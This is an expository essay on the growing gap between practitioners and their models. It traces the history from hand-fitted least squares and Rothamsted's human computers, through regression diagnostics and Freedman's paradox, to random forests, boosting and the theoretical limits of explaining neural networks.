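# The widening gap between practitioners and their models

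## What separates a practitioner from a model

A statistical model is a formula or program that turns inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, into an output, such as the risk of heart disease. Fitting, which machine-learning researchers call training, is an optimisation procedure that adjusts numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the outputs match recorded data or earn a high score. The practitioner is the person who builds the model or answers for it, such as a statistician, data scientist or machine-learning researcher.

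Legendre published the method of least squares, still the usual way to fit a straight line, in 1805, and Gauss published it in 1809. For a long time after that, practitioners chose every term in a model and could follow every calculation. They have since handed software the arithmetic, then much of the choice of variables and settings, and lately a good part of the research. Meanwhile, models have grown from a few parameters to billions. Practitioners are now responsible for models they understand much less well than their predecessors understood theirs, though how much less depends on what understanding a model means.

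### A line fitted by hand

Suppose an analyst has five pairs of measurements, (1,2), (2,3), (3,5), (4,4) and (5,6), and wants the straight line that comes closest to them. The least squares line is the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. Calculus gives formulas for its slope and intercept. The slope is the sum of the products of the x and y deviations from their means, divided by the sum of the squared x deviations. The intercept is the mean of y minus the slope times the mean of x.

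The means here are 3 and 4. The x deviations are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the y deviations are −2, −1, 1, 0 and 2. Their products add up to 9 and the squared x deviations to 10, so the slope is 0.9 and the intercept is 4 − 2.7 = 1.3. Subtracting the line's values from the measurements leaves the residuals:

| x | Measured y | Line: 1.3 + 0.9x | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.1 | −0.1 |
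| 3 | 5 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.9 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.8 | +0.2 |

Two residuals stand out, and they have opposite signs. An analyst who has just written these numbers down may well notice that swapping the 5 and the 4 would put all five points exactly on the line y = 1 + x. Someone may have copied two readings in the wrong order, or the measurements may just be noisy. The analyst cannot tell which from the arithmetic alone and has to check the notebook, but would have had no reason to check it without doing the arithmetic.

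The sums also show how much each measurement matters. The point at x = 3 has an x deviation of zero, so raising it by any amount changes only the intercept. Raising the point at x = 5 by one unit increases the slope by 0.2. The user of a regression program can get the same 0.9 and 1.3 instantly without working through any of this.

### The same line by gradient descent

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. No formula gives the best weights, so practitioners use gradient descent, which also works on the five points above.

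The fit starts with a slope and intercept of 0, where the average squared error is 18. Calculus shows that, at this point, the error falls at a rate of 27.6 per unit of slope and 8 per unit of intercept. Each parameter then moves a small amount in the direction that lowers the error. With a step size of 0.01, the slope becomes 0.276, the intercept becomes 0.08, and the error drops to about 10.7. After a few thousand repetitions, the line settles at a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of 1.3. The step size, or learning rate, is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses outside the fitting.

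Training a network follows the same recipe with millions of weights and a random starting point, but the result means less to a reader. A slope of 0.9 means that y rises by 0.9 when x rises by 1. A single network weight usually has no meaning on its own, because its effect depends on the weights around it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that fitting a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, while nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem. A practitioner can and should still list a network's residuals, but no short calculation traces a large residual back to the parameters responsible for it.

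### Procedure, function and reasons

A practitioner might know three separate things about a model: the procedure that fitted it, the resulting function (what the model does with an input, and how), and why this procedure and these data produced that function rather than another. The analyst with the five points learns all three more or less automatically by doing the work.

Practitioners can know a network's procedure without knowing its function. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, consider a network that recognises objects in photographs. Fewer than 100 lines of code define it, and students learn in a course what those lines do. After training, it consists of millions of weights. Researchers can look up every weight and compute every intermediate value, so in one sense they have a complete description, but they cannot say how the network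 tells a cat from a dog. Even their knowledge of the procedure is incomplete if Lipton is right that the optimisation methods behind deep learning are heuristics whose success researchers cannot explain.

A practitioner can also know what function a model computes without knowing why it came out that way. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk with vaccination among its inputs. The coefficient on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. This is probably because frail people get more vaccinations and also more flu, so without a measure of frailty, the coefficient on vaccination reflects the extra illness. Anyone can read the formula and correctly describe what it computes, but explaining the coefficient's sign requires knowing who got vaccinated and which variables the analyst left out. This is even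 harder with the largest models, because no one could read all the training data.

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that knowing how a network is built and trained is more useful than knowing its weights. Architectures, learning rules and objectives help people build the next system, whereas a set of weights is of little use beyond the task it already performs. This seems right for an engineer, but it is less reassuring for a hospital that has to answer for one particular model, because its patients are affected by the function that model has learned.

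### What a person can follow

People can see a black-box model's inputs and outputs but can't follow how it gets from one to the other. A glass-box model is simple enough that a person can see how it reaches its output. The boundary between the two is vague, but the statisticians Przemyslaw Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski put the limit of what most people can follow closer to 10 coefficients than to 100.

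Lipton's notion of simulatability makes the idea more exact. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. The hand-fitted line needs one multiplication and one addition. A network with a million weights, each used once in the calculation, would need about a million multiplications. At ten seconds each, these would take nearly a year of eight-hour days for one prediction, and the person would almost certainly make a mistake. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton says human capacity is limited enough that the range of reasonable times spans only a few orders of magnitude.

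A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, complicates the definition. It may have thousands of branches, too many to take in, but each prediction follows a single short path. A person may therefore be able to simulate each prediction without grasping the whole model. Linear models are not always easy to understand either. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, gives the sparse linear model as the standard glass box, because a reader needs just one pass over the few inputs with nonzero coefficients, but adds that linear models become unwieldy when many coefficients are nonzero.

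When a model is too complicated to read, practitioners turn to post hoc explanations, which are accounts of its behaviour that a separate method produces after training. These explanations should be faithful, meaning that they describe what the model actually computes. Lipton discusses a system in which one model picks the moves in a game and another explains the strategy in words. Its builders trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given. The second model's explanations can therefore sound sensible but have little to do with how the first model picked the move.

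Faithfulness comes in degrees. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026), a mathematical preprint, gives the strictest definition. Under it, a completely faithful explanation must distinguish the model's behaviour from all others, and a suitable program must be able to compute the model's output probabilities from the explanation and the input, to any precision. The equation "Y = 1.3 + 0.9x" meets this definition for the hand-fitted line, but hardly any explanation of a large model is meant to.

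### From domain knowledge to validation

Biecek and Burzykowski also describe how practitioners' effort has shifted. In classical statistical modelling, most of it went into the domain. Analysts explored the data by hand, talked to experts and transformed variables until a simple formula would work, then tested hypotheses they had stated beforehand. Machine learning shifted the effort to computation. Flexible models pick out useful features from large data sets, so practitioners explore the domain only shallowly. They concentrate on cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the data and scoring on the rest, in rotation, and they revise the model when the scores are poor. As software automates exploration and fitting, Biecek and Burzykowski expect the effort to shift again, to validation, meaning checks of a finished model for bias by sex, race or age, for performance that declines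 as the world changes, and for conflicts with what experts know.

The sketch is approximate, since it rests on professional judgement rather than recorded hours. It does show a problem with validation, which requires domain knowledge that practitioners used to pick up while building the model. The analyst with five points came across the suspicious pair of readings while working. Someone who receives a finished model has to think of the possible fault first and then design a test for it.

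Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, take the idea further and propose a discipline with the trained model as its object. A data scientist typically holds one data set fixed and tries many models on it. In their scheme the model stays fixed and the data vary, and verification is the first task. They grade it in levels:

- Level 0 is no check at all.
- Level 1 is a check on the training data. The hand-fitted line gets this far: it accounts for 81% of the variation in y, measured on the same five points.
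- Level 2 uses held-out data that resemble the training data.
- Level 3 uses data from a different period, place or device.
- Level 4 is a deliberate search for inputs that make the model fail, with limited access to its internal structure.
- Level 5 is the same search with full access.

Biecek and Samek write that practitioners rarely reach the upper levels of the ladder. Most of the levels require no knowledge of how the model works, which makes them practical for black boxes, but a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try.

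### Model size and the length of an explanation

Explanations may not be able to keep up as models grow. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) questioned whether a short summary could account for a complex model, since people often build such models to express hypotheses they could not have stated concisely. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) argues that an explanation has a maximum useful size because too much information overwhelms the reader. Anything short of a full listing of the parameters and activations (the values that the units take for a given input) leaves something out. As the number of parameters rises, an explanation of the same form has to discard a larger share of the model and ends up further from the computation behind the prediction. Sarkar grants that pictures can sometimes carry more than text, but this increases the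 maximum size only a little.

Parameter count is a flawed measure because it limits how complicated a function can be, but the function may be far simpler. If we replace the slope of the hand-fitted line with the sum of a thousand parameters, each equal to 0.0009, the model has 1,001 parameters, but the old formula still describes it exactly. Real networks also have redundant parameters. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review, cites work in which researchers could predict as many as 95% of a model's weights from the other 5%. Conversely, a regression with several hundred coefficients is tiny by current standards, but a person may find it harder to follow than a compact neural network.

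Physics has the best-known case of a huge system with a short description. Engineers predict fluid flow with the Navier–Stokes equations, which ignore the particles that make up the fluid. Sarkar uses this example to suggest that individual parameters may be the wrong level at which to explain a network. But it also weakens his compression argument, because engineers lose almost nothing by leaving out the particles. Some philosophers go further and treat compression as part of understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) cites Kepler, who condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adopts Daniel Wilkenfeld's account, in which a person understands a subject better if they can generate more information about it from less memorised material.

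Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a trained network has its own Kepler's laws. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a compact set of rules for Go, and any short list leaves out a great deal that would improve play. They also reject the comparison between brains and gases, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have little memory, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of a lifetime. Network weights seem to resemble brain cells in this respect, since they store particulars from the training data. In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording reported that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could not easily be compressed below about 100,000 free parameters, and that people could not understand the compressed versions either.

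Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a given function, is a better measure than the parameter count. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that any explanation with a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must disagree with it on some inputs. Sarkar's loss is therefore real when complexity is measured this way. But no general method can calculate this measure, so a practitioner cannot simply look up how far a particular model will compress.

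According to Suzuki and Wang, the complexity of a task limits how short a completely faithful explanation of an accurate model can be. They define this complexity as the average length of the shortest program that produces the true output from the input. Their inequality states that, apart from small terms, the length of the explanation plus the model's prediction error cannot be less than the task's complexity. They measure the error as the expected logarithm of the model's perplexity, a standard score on which lower is better. A model that predicts well on a complicated task therefore has no short and completely faithful explanation, whatever its size. Brevity is necessary for understanding here but not sufficient, since even a short program can be hard to follow.

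Sarkar's conclusion therefore still holds for the models that worried him, but for a different reason. People have mostly used larger networks for broader tasks, moving from reading handwritten digits to answering questions on almost any subject, and the breadth of the task rules out a short, complete explanation. These theorems don't imply that an explanation must lose more when a network grows but its task stays the same.

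Partial explanations are also more feasible than the word "limit" suggests. Rao shows that an explanation confined to one region of inputs can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate there, and Suzuki and Wang advise explaining only the behaviour that matters for the application. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested a related trade-off on 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The researchers tried several ways of proving a minimum level of performance for each network. Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, but proofs that used more knowledge of the network's mechanism tended to be shorter. The correlation was only suggestive, and the networks were much smaller than commercial ones. Still, the result is some evidence that how short an explanation can be depends partly on how well its writer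 understands the network.

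## From hand calculation to regression software, 1900 to 1983

In the first half of the twentieth century, fitting a regression took a lot of multiplication. For a regression with several predictors, or input variables, an analyst had to compute a sum of products for every pair of columns in the data, then solve a set of simultaneous equations for the coefficients. With six predictors and 16 observations, the sums alone take 448 multiplications, a little over an hour's work at ten seconds each. With 50 predictors and 100 observations, they take 132,600 multiplications, or 46 eight-hour days, so analysts had good reason to think about a variable before adding it.

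### Fisher's calculator and the women who computed

Ronald Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, did his own calculations at Rothamsted Experimental Station, an agricultural research institute in England. Frank Yates, who joined him there in 1931 and later ran the statistics department, thought the arithmetic had benefited the theory. In *Computers, the second revolution in statistics*, Yates (1966) recalled that Fisher had treated computing as very much a part of statistics, and credited him with the tradition that a good theoretical statistician must also compute. Soon after arriving, Fisher persuaded the station to buy a Millionaire, a mechanical calculator that seemed a great extravagance for an agricultural institute. Yates was still using it in 1966.

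Yates wrote in *Theory and Practice in Statistics* (1968) that Fisher developed his principles of experimental design over several years of designing and interpreting real experiments for biologists, not by pure mathematics, and that the methods of analysis came before the methods of design. In *The Influence of Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1951), Yates pointed out that Fisher had also worked at Rothamsted for five years before publishing *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, the book that spread his ideas.

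Statisticians of the period often did not do all their own sums, so we can't assume that hand calculation gave them a close knowledge of their models. Parolini (2015), in *From Computing Girls to Data Processors*, counts over 200 women who worked as assistants in the Rothamsted statistics department between the 1920s and 1990. They had no university education, and most came from the surrounding area. The statisticians set the method, and until the 1950s the assistants did the squares, square roots and unit conversions. In December 1931 two of them, Florence Pennells and Kitty Rolt, asked Fisher for more money. They earned 22s 6d and 12s a week, while a male assistant statistician earned about £7, roughly six and twelve times as much. Fisher answered sympathetically but wanted proof that they could compute more, and the request failed.

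Different people therefore already understood different parts of a calculation. The assistants did the arithmetic but knew only basic statistics. When the farm manager asked Pennells and Rolt for some correlations from a sheep experiment, they wrote to Yates for advice. The statisticians understood the method but may have seen few of the individual sums.

American laboratories divided the work in much the same way, as Grier describes in *The Origins of Statistical Computing* (2006). In the 1920s, punched-card tabulators could accumulate the sums for a regression, but human "computers" with desk calculators still had to solve the equations. H. T. Davis, who ran a laboratory at Indiana University, once realised that his computers had used the wrong values in a calculation for a physicist. He persuaded the physicist to repeat the experiment with those values. In 1931 the financier Alfred Cowles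 asked Davis about regressions with 20 or 30 predictors and thousands of observations, and Davis saw immediately that his staff could not do them by hand.

Hand calculation did not guarantee good judgement either. Henry Wallace, who co-wrote a 1925 pamphlet on regression arithmetic and later became US vice president, tried to correlate the weather with the positions of the planets. Yates describes a well-known economist who had to estimate how far European crop yields would fall if the invasion of North Africa cut off phosphate supplies. The economist plotted each country's wheat yield against its phosphate use, saw a clear relationship and predicted a dramatic fall. But countries that used more phosphate also differed in soil, climate and farming practice, and soil holds reserves of phosphate. Yates and his colleagues knew from earlier fertiliser studies that the immediate loss would be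 trivial. The economist had presumably looked at every point on the graph, but he didn't know enough about fertiliser to interpret it correctly.

### Yates and the second revolution

Rothamsted's first electronic computer was a prototype called the Elliott 401. Such machines were rare and expensive in the early 1950s, and according to Parolini, Yates's contacts from wartime operational research helped the department get one. Yates believed it was the first computer to work only on statistics. Fisher once called electronic computing "meccano arithmetic", after the toy construction sets, but Yates thought Fisher later saw its possibilities.

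The number of assistants rose from 20 in 1953 to 28 in 1964 as they moved from calculating to punching and checking paper tape. Yates claimed that the Elliott had reduced the clerical work around each analysis to a minimum. But Vera Wiltsher, who started in 1961 at 17, remembered that the computer's output was so crude that she still had to work out standard errors on a desk machine, and a colleague checked everything she did. The next computer made most of these hand calculations unnecessary. Yates saw it as an advantage that assistants no longer needed training in the analysis of variance. Parolini calls the same change deskilling, because the assistants gradually lost control of the calculations.

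Yates wanted statisticians to use computers much more than they did, but he worried about who was writing the programs. In his 1968 address he predicted that computers would soon do almost all large statistical calculations, often through a console on the user's desk, and that the available programs would largely determine which methods people used. He complained that many of these programs seemed to be the work of programmers "with only a smattering of statistics acquired from some outdated textbook". He urged statisticians to write general programs themselves, with each team covering the branch it knew best.

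### Longley's test of the arithmetic

Some programs could not even be trusted with the arithmetic. Longley (1967) tested several on American economic data that later became a standard benchmark. statsmodels' *Longley dataset*, part of a current statistics package, lists 16 yearly observations from 1947 to 1962. The task is to predict total employment from six variables. These are the first two rows, from the copy at mldata (2005), with people in thousands and gross national product (GNP) in millions of dollars:

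| Year | Employed | Price index | GNP | Unemployed | Armed forces | Population over 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 60,323 | 83.0 | 234,289 | 2,356 | 1,590 | 107,608 |
| 1948 | 61,122 | 88.5 | 259,426 | 2,325 | 1,456 | 108,632 |

Prices, GNP and population all rose with the year. The other five predictors account for more than 99.9% of the variation in GNP, so GNP's coefficient depends on the remaining variation, which is less than 0.1%. Statisticians call such predictors nearly collinear.

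Longley worked out the coefficients on a desk calculator and found that the programs' results differed from his and from one another. Some programs got even the first digit of a coefficient wrong. He could get accurate results from most of them only by changing the data or the program.

The cause was rounding. Most computers of the time carried about eight digits, and many programs used methods better suited to a desk calculator. One common shortcut for measuring a variable's spread is to sum the squares of the raw values, then subtract the square of their total divided by the number of values. For the values 10,001, 10,002 and 10,003, the two quantities are 300,120,014 and 300,120,012, and the difference is 2. A machine with eight digits stores both as 300,120,010 and gets 0. Subtracting the mean first leaves −1, 0 and 1, whose squares add to 2. A person doing this by hand would probably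 subtract 10,000 from each value to save effort, and would notice an answer of 0 for three different numbers.

Near-collinearity makes the error worse because the program must again subtract nearly equal quantities, this time to isolate the part of GNP that the other predictors leave unexplained. Each subtraction removes correct leading digits and keeps the rounding error. The printout looked the same whether or not this had happened, and Longley complained that users had no way of knowing whether their results were accurate.

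Programmers could fix the numerical errors Longley found with more digits and better algorithms, and largely did. But in *The Acceptability of Regression Solutions*, Beaton, Rubin and Barone (1972) argued that even the numerically accurate solution for Longley's data was probably an unreasonable estimate. Its coefficient on GNP is negative, which would mean that higher output goes with fewer jobs when the other predictors are held fixed. They blamed the accuracy of the data and the choice of model, which may affect the solution more than the method of computing it does. Published economic figures are rounded, and when predictors are this close to collinear, a change too small to appear in those figures can move the coefficients, however precise the program.

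### Plots and diagnostics

By the 1970s some statisticians were saying that computers had distanced them from their data. Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, noted that large economic models had grown from twenty equations to a thousand in two decades. Researchers would receive a tape of data, spend a frustrating day or two getting a program to read it, and then start the estimation. With the older, slower methods, they had been more likely to notice peculiarities in the data. Welsch and Kuh wanted to use the computer's power to examine the data as well as to fit the model, rather than go back to desk calculators.

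In his 1977 book *Exploratory Data Analysis*, the American statistician John Tukey set out pencil-and-paper methods for looking at data before committing to a model. Analysts sort the values, draw simple plots, make a rough fit, subtract it and study what remains. Tukey's box plot, for example, shows the median and the middle half of the values and marks distant points individually. These methods restored the chance of finding a fault that nobody had thought to test for. Tukey did not treat patterns found this way as proven until they were separately confirmed.

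Frank Anscombe, a former colleague of Yates at Rothamsted, made the case for plotting in 1973 with four small invented data sets. Each has 11 points, a mean x of 9, a mean y of 7.5, and a least squares line of y = 3 + 0.5x that accounts for 67% of the variation in y. A regression program prints practically the same output for all four, but their plots look very different. The first shows an ordinary scatter around a line, and the second shows a smooth curve. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a line and one lies far above it. In the fourth, ten points share the same x, so the remaining point alone determines the slope. Plotting gave analysts back a quick way to see whether a straight line was a sensible description of their data.

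Plots are less help with many predictors. Welsch and Kuh pointed out that looking at variables separately can miss an observation that is odd only in combination. A height of 190 cm and a weight of 50 kg are each unremarkable, for instance, but few people have both. In 1977 the statistician R. Dennis Cook published a measure that works with any number of predictors. It compares the model's predictions for all the data before and after deleting observation i and refitting:

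D_i = Σ_j (ŷ_j − ŷ_j(i))² / (p s²)

Here ŷ_j is the original prediction for observation j, and ŷ_j(i) is the prediction after the deletion. The number of coefficients, including the intercept, is p, and s² is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p, where n is the number of observations. Nobody has to refit anything, because the same value follows from the original fit:

D_i = [e_i² / (p s²)] × [h_i / (1 − h_i)²]

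The residual is e_i, and h_i is the leverage, which measures how far an observation's predictors are from the rest and therefore how strongly it can pull on the fit. For a straight line, the leverage is 1/n plus the squared x deviation divided by the sum of all the squared x deviations. The five points that the analyst fitted by hand in the previous section give these values:

| x | Residual | Leverage | Cook's distance |
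|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.005 |
| 3 | +1.0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0.39 |
| 5 | +0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

The point at x = 3 has the largest residual, but the point at x = 4 has more influence because it is further from the middle. Deleting it raises the slope from 0.9 to 1.03. Someone may have copied the readings at x = 3 and x = 4 in the wrong order, so a person who never did the arithmetic can find the same suspect readings using Cook's distance. The signal is weak, since both distances are well below 1, the level at which analysts usually start to worry. They are low partly because the formula deletes one point at a time and a swap involves two.

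Anscombe's data sets show where the measure works and where it doesn't:

| Data set | What a plot shows | Largest Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|
| First | Loose scatter around a line | 0.49 |
| Second | Smooth curve | 0.81, at both ends |
| Third | A line and one stray point | 1.39, at the stray point |
| Fourth | Ten points at x = 8, one at x = 19 | Undefined at x = 19 |

Cook's distance finds the stray point in the third set. In the fourth, the slope cannot be calculated without the point at x = 19, but that point's leverage is 1, the highest possible value, which is enough to flag it. Welsch and Kuh say of a similar case that such data amount to two points rather than n. In the second set, the points at both ends have fairly high Cook's distances although neither is wrong. A straight line is the wrong model for these data, and the analyst needs the plot to see this.

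Diagnostic plots and Cook's distance were forerunners of post hoc explanation. A plot helps the practitioner judge the fitted function, and Cook's distance partly explains why the data produced it. Cook's distance is faithful because its formula gives exactly the same result as deleting a point and refitting. This exactness comes from the algebra of least squares, so it doesn't carry over to a network trained by gradient descent.

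### Handing over the choice of variables

Computing soon became so cheap that the cost of an extra variable stopped mattering. Grier estimates that with a personal computer, a statistician could do more in an hour than the US Department of Agriculture's laboratory had done in all of 1924. Even so, 50 candidate predictors allow more than a thousand million million different subsets, far too many to try. In 1960 M. A. Efroymson published a procedure that tries only a small fraction of them. Statisticians call it stepwise regression:

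1. Start with no predictors in the model.
2. For each candidate, calculate how much adding it would reduce the sum of squared residuals, and divide by the residual variance that would remain. This ratio is the F statistic.
3. Add the candidate with the largest F, provided it exceeds a threshold.
4. Recalculate F for the predictors already in the model, and remove the weakest if it falls below a second threshold. A predictor can become redundant when a similar one joins it.
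5. Repeat until no variable qualifies to enter or leave.

A simpler variant, backward elimination, starts with every candidate and keeps dropping the least significant one. Yates described a case from 1965 under the heading "Reckless use of Regression Analysis". A plant physiologist had measured photosynthesis in cotton at 15-minute intervals, along with light, air dryness, air temperature and time of day. He gave a program these four predictors with their squares and products and let it eliminate terms. The final equation contained one square and four products, but none of the four variables on its own.

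Yates objected that a model containing a product of variables should also contain each of those variables on its own. One reason is that the equation otherwise depends on the units. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit turns the product of light and temperature into a new product plus a term in light alone, and the program had dropped that term. Yates would have started from simple terms, fitted each temperature separately and plotted the residuals. He was reluctant to blame the physiologist, who was not a statistician and had only used the tool the computer provided.

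### Freedman's noise

Regression programs print a p-value for each coefficient and one for the model as a whole. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real relationship, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed in *A Note on Screening Regression Equations* that p-values can be badly misleading after a search for predictors. He had a computer fill a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers. He used one column as the outcome and the other 50 as predictors, so no predictor had a real relationship with the outcome.

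Freedman first fitted all 50 predictors. He then kept those that passed a lenient test, with p-values below 0.25, and fitted the model again to the same data:

| | First fit | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors | 50 | 15 |
| R² (share of variation explained) | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| p-value of the whole model | 0.53 | 0.0005 |
| Predictors with p below 0.25 | 15 | 14 |
| Predictors with p below 0.05 | 1 | 6 |

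The second model appears to have found a real relationship. Freedman ran the simulation ten times, and a statistics blogger reran it 1,000 times in *Freedman's paradox* (Alexej, 2017). On average, R² fell from 0.50 to 0.31 after screening, while the model's overall p-value fell from 0.50 to 0.011.

With 100 observations, each noise predictor explains about a hundredth of the variation by chance, so 50 of them explain about half, which gives the R² of 0.50. The test of the whole model allows for this by comparing the variation explained per predictor with the variation left over per remaining degree of freedom (here, observations minus predictors). In the first fit, the two are about equal.

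Screening makes the p-value misleading. A noise variable survives only if it happens to fit these particular data well, and with uncorrelated predictors the survivors explain on average nearly three times as much variation as noise variables in general. The program has no record of the 35 variables that failed, so it calculates the p-value as though the analyst had chosen the 15 survivors before seeing any data, which makes their fit look remarkably good. The arithmetic is correct, but the p-value no longer gives the probability that noise would produce such a result, because the calculation leaves out the search. Stepwise regression has the same defect from its first step. If 50 independent noise variables are each tested at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is about 92%.

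Plots and Cook's distance are little help here. A regression on screened noise has ordinary residuals and may have no unusually influential points, and a plot of the outcome against one of the variables that passed the screen shows a weak but plausible trend. A practitioner who receives only the second model has all 15 coefficients and could work out any prediction by hand, but can't tell that the model is worthless without knowing about the first fit.

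Statisticians have since found ways to correct for the search. Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992, a different Freedman), in *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression*, warned that the false-positive rate becomes a practical concern when there is more than one candidate variable for every four observations. *Honest Confidence Intervals for the Error Variance in Stepwise Regression* adjusts for selection and finds that this matters most with many candidates, particularly when they outnumber the observations. *Exact Post Model Selection Inference for Marginal Screening* derives tests that remain valid after one specific screening rule. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (2010) averages over many models instead of choosing one. With 20 predictors, this meant fitting all 1,048,576 possible models, and the earlier Freedman's 50 predictors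 would have required too much computing.

Most of these corrections depend on knowing how the selection worked. A program can follow a fixed rule, but people also search informally. Welsch and Kuh described researchers who refit the same data many times until the test statistics, R² and the signs of the coefficients all look right. Few analysts could reconstruct such a search afterwards. Welsch and Kuh also saw that their own remedy, getting closer to the data, could make this worse, because it helps researchers find more errors but also tempts them more to make up theories that suit the data. They thought the most practical safeguard was to test the model on data that had been unavailable before. This works even when nobody remembers how the variables were chosen, provided the analyst doesn't try many models on the new data and keep the one that scores best.

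## Ensembles and early neural networks, 1986 to 2015

Stepwise regression automated the choice of variables, but the analyst still chose the form of the model, which was a sum of the variables, each multiplied by a coefficient. To include a curve or a product of two variables, the analyst had to add it to the list of candidates. Ensembles, which combine the outputs of many smaller models, and neural networks automated this choice as well by constructing such terms during fitting. By 2001 they were predicting better than regression on many problems.

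### Terms that nobody chose

Gradient descent uses the rate at which the error changes with each weight, which isn't obvious for a weight several layers from the output. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates these rates by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output.

The smallest example has one input x, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit computes h = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), and the output is v × h. Suppose that x = 1, w = 0 and v = 2, and that the correct answer is 0:

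1. The hidden unit gives 0.5 and the output is 1, so the squared error is 1.
2. At this point the error rises at a rate of 2 per unit of output.
3. The output rises by 0.5 per unit of v, so the error rises at a rate of 2 × 0.5 = 1 per unit of v.
4. The output rises by 2 per unit of h, and h rises by 0.25 per unit of w, so the error rises at a rate of 2 × 2 × 0.25 = 1 per unit of w.
5. With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights fall by 0.1 and the error drops to about 0.81.

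The correction to w depended on the value of v, which was 2. In a larger network the hidden units develop together in this way, and what each one detects depends on the data and the random starting weights. Rumelhart and his colleagues trained a network on two invented family trees, one English and one Italian, using arbitrary labels for the people. One hidden unit learned to separate the English from the Italians, and another tracked each person's generation, although nobody had supplied either as a variable. The researchers could recognise these features because the layer had only six units and they had drawn the family trees themselves.

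Decision trees also choose their own terms, but people can read the result. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, recalled showing Colorado judges a large tree modeling court delays. One branch separated District N, where cases took longer, and he heard a judge say that this confirmed what he had long suspected of his colleagues there.

Single trees predict only moderately well. Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, preferred the random forest:

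1. Draw cases at random from the data, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. Some cases appear twice and about a third don't appear at all.
2. Grow a tree on this sample. At each branch, pick a few variables at random and use the best split among them.
3. Repeat until there are 100 trees or so, then let them vote on each new case.

If 101 trees were each right 60% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Trees grown from the same data share many mistakes, so the real gain is smaller, and the random choice of variables helps to make them differ. Breiman reported these error rates on new cases:

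| Data set | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

If each path through a tree has ten questions, a forest of 100 trees needs 1,000 comparisons for one prediction. At ten seconds each, a person could work through them in under three hours, but would have only a vote count and little idea of why the trees produced those votes. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

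Boosting, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire made practical in the 1990s, builds trees one after another so that each concentrates on the errors that remain. In Jerome Friedman's version, each new tree fits the current residuals. Here it is on the five points that the analyst fitted by hand, with trees that ask just one question:

| x | Measured y | Start at the mean | Add tree 1: is x below 2.5? | Add tree 2: is x below 4.5? |
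|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The sum of squared residuals falls from 10 to 2.5 and then to 1.25, below the straight line's 1.9. If the process runs long enough, the fit passes through all five points, and the residuals at x = 3 and x = 4, which had suggested a possible copying error, shrink to zero. A practitioner can use held-out data to decide when to stop, but the held-out score doesn't identify those two readings as suspect.

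### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman's "The Two Cultures" used such results to argue about the purpose of statistics. He estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed a model of how nature had produced the data, such as a linear regression, and then fitted its coefficients. The other 2%, along with many computer scientists, treated that process as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted new cases well.

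Breiman's main complaint was that conclusions from a fitted regression describe the regression, and apply to the world only if the regression resembles it. The usual ways of checking this were weak. When he simulated data with seven predictors and varying amounts of curvature, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. William Cleveland, a pioneer of residual plots, admitted at a Berkeley seminar in 1993 that the plots could not reveal a poor fit in more than four or five dimensions. Breiman wanted to judge models by how well they predicted cases that had not been used to fit them.

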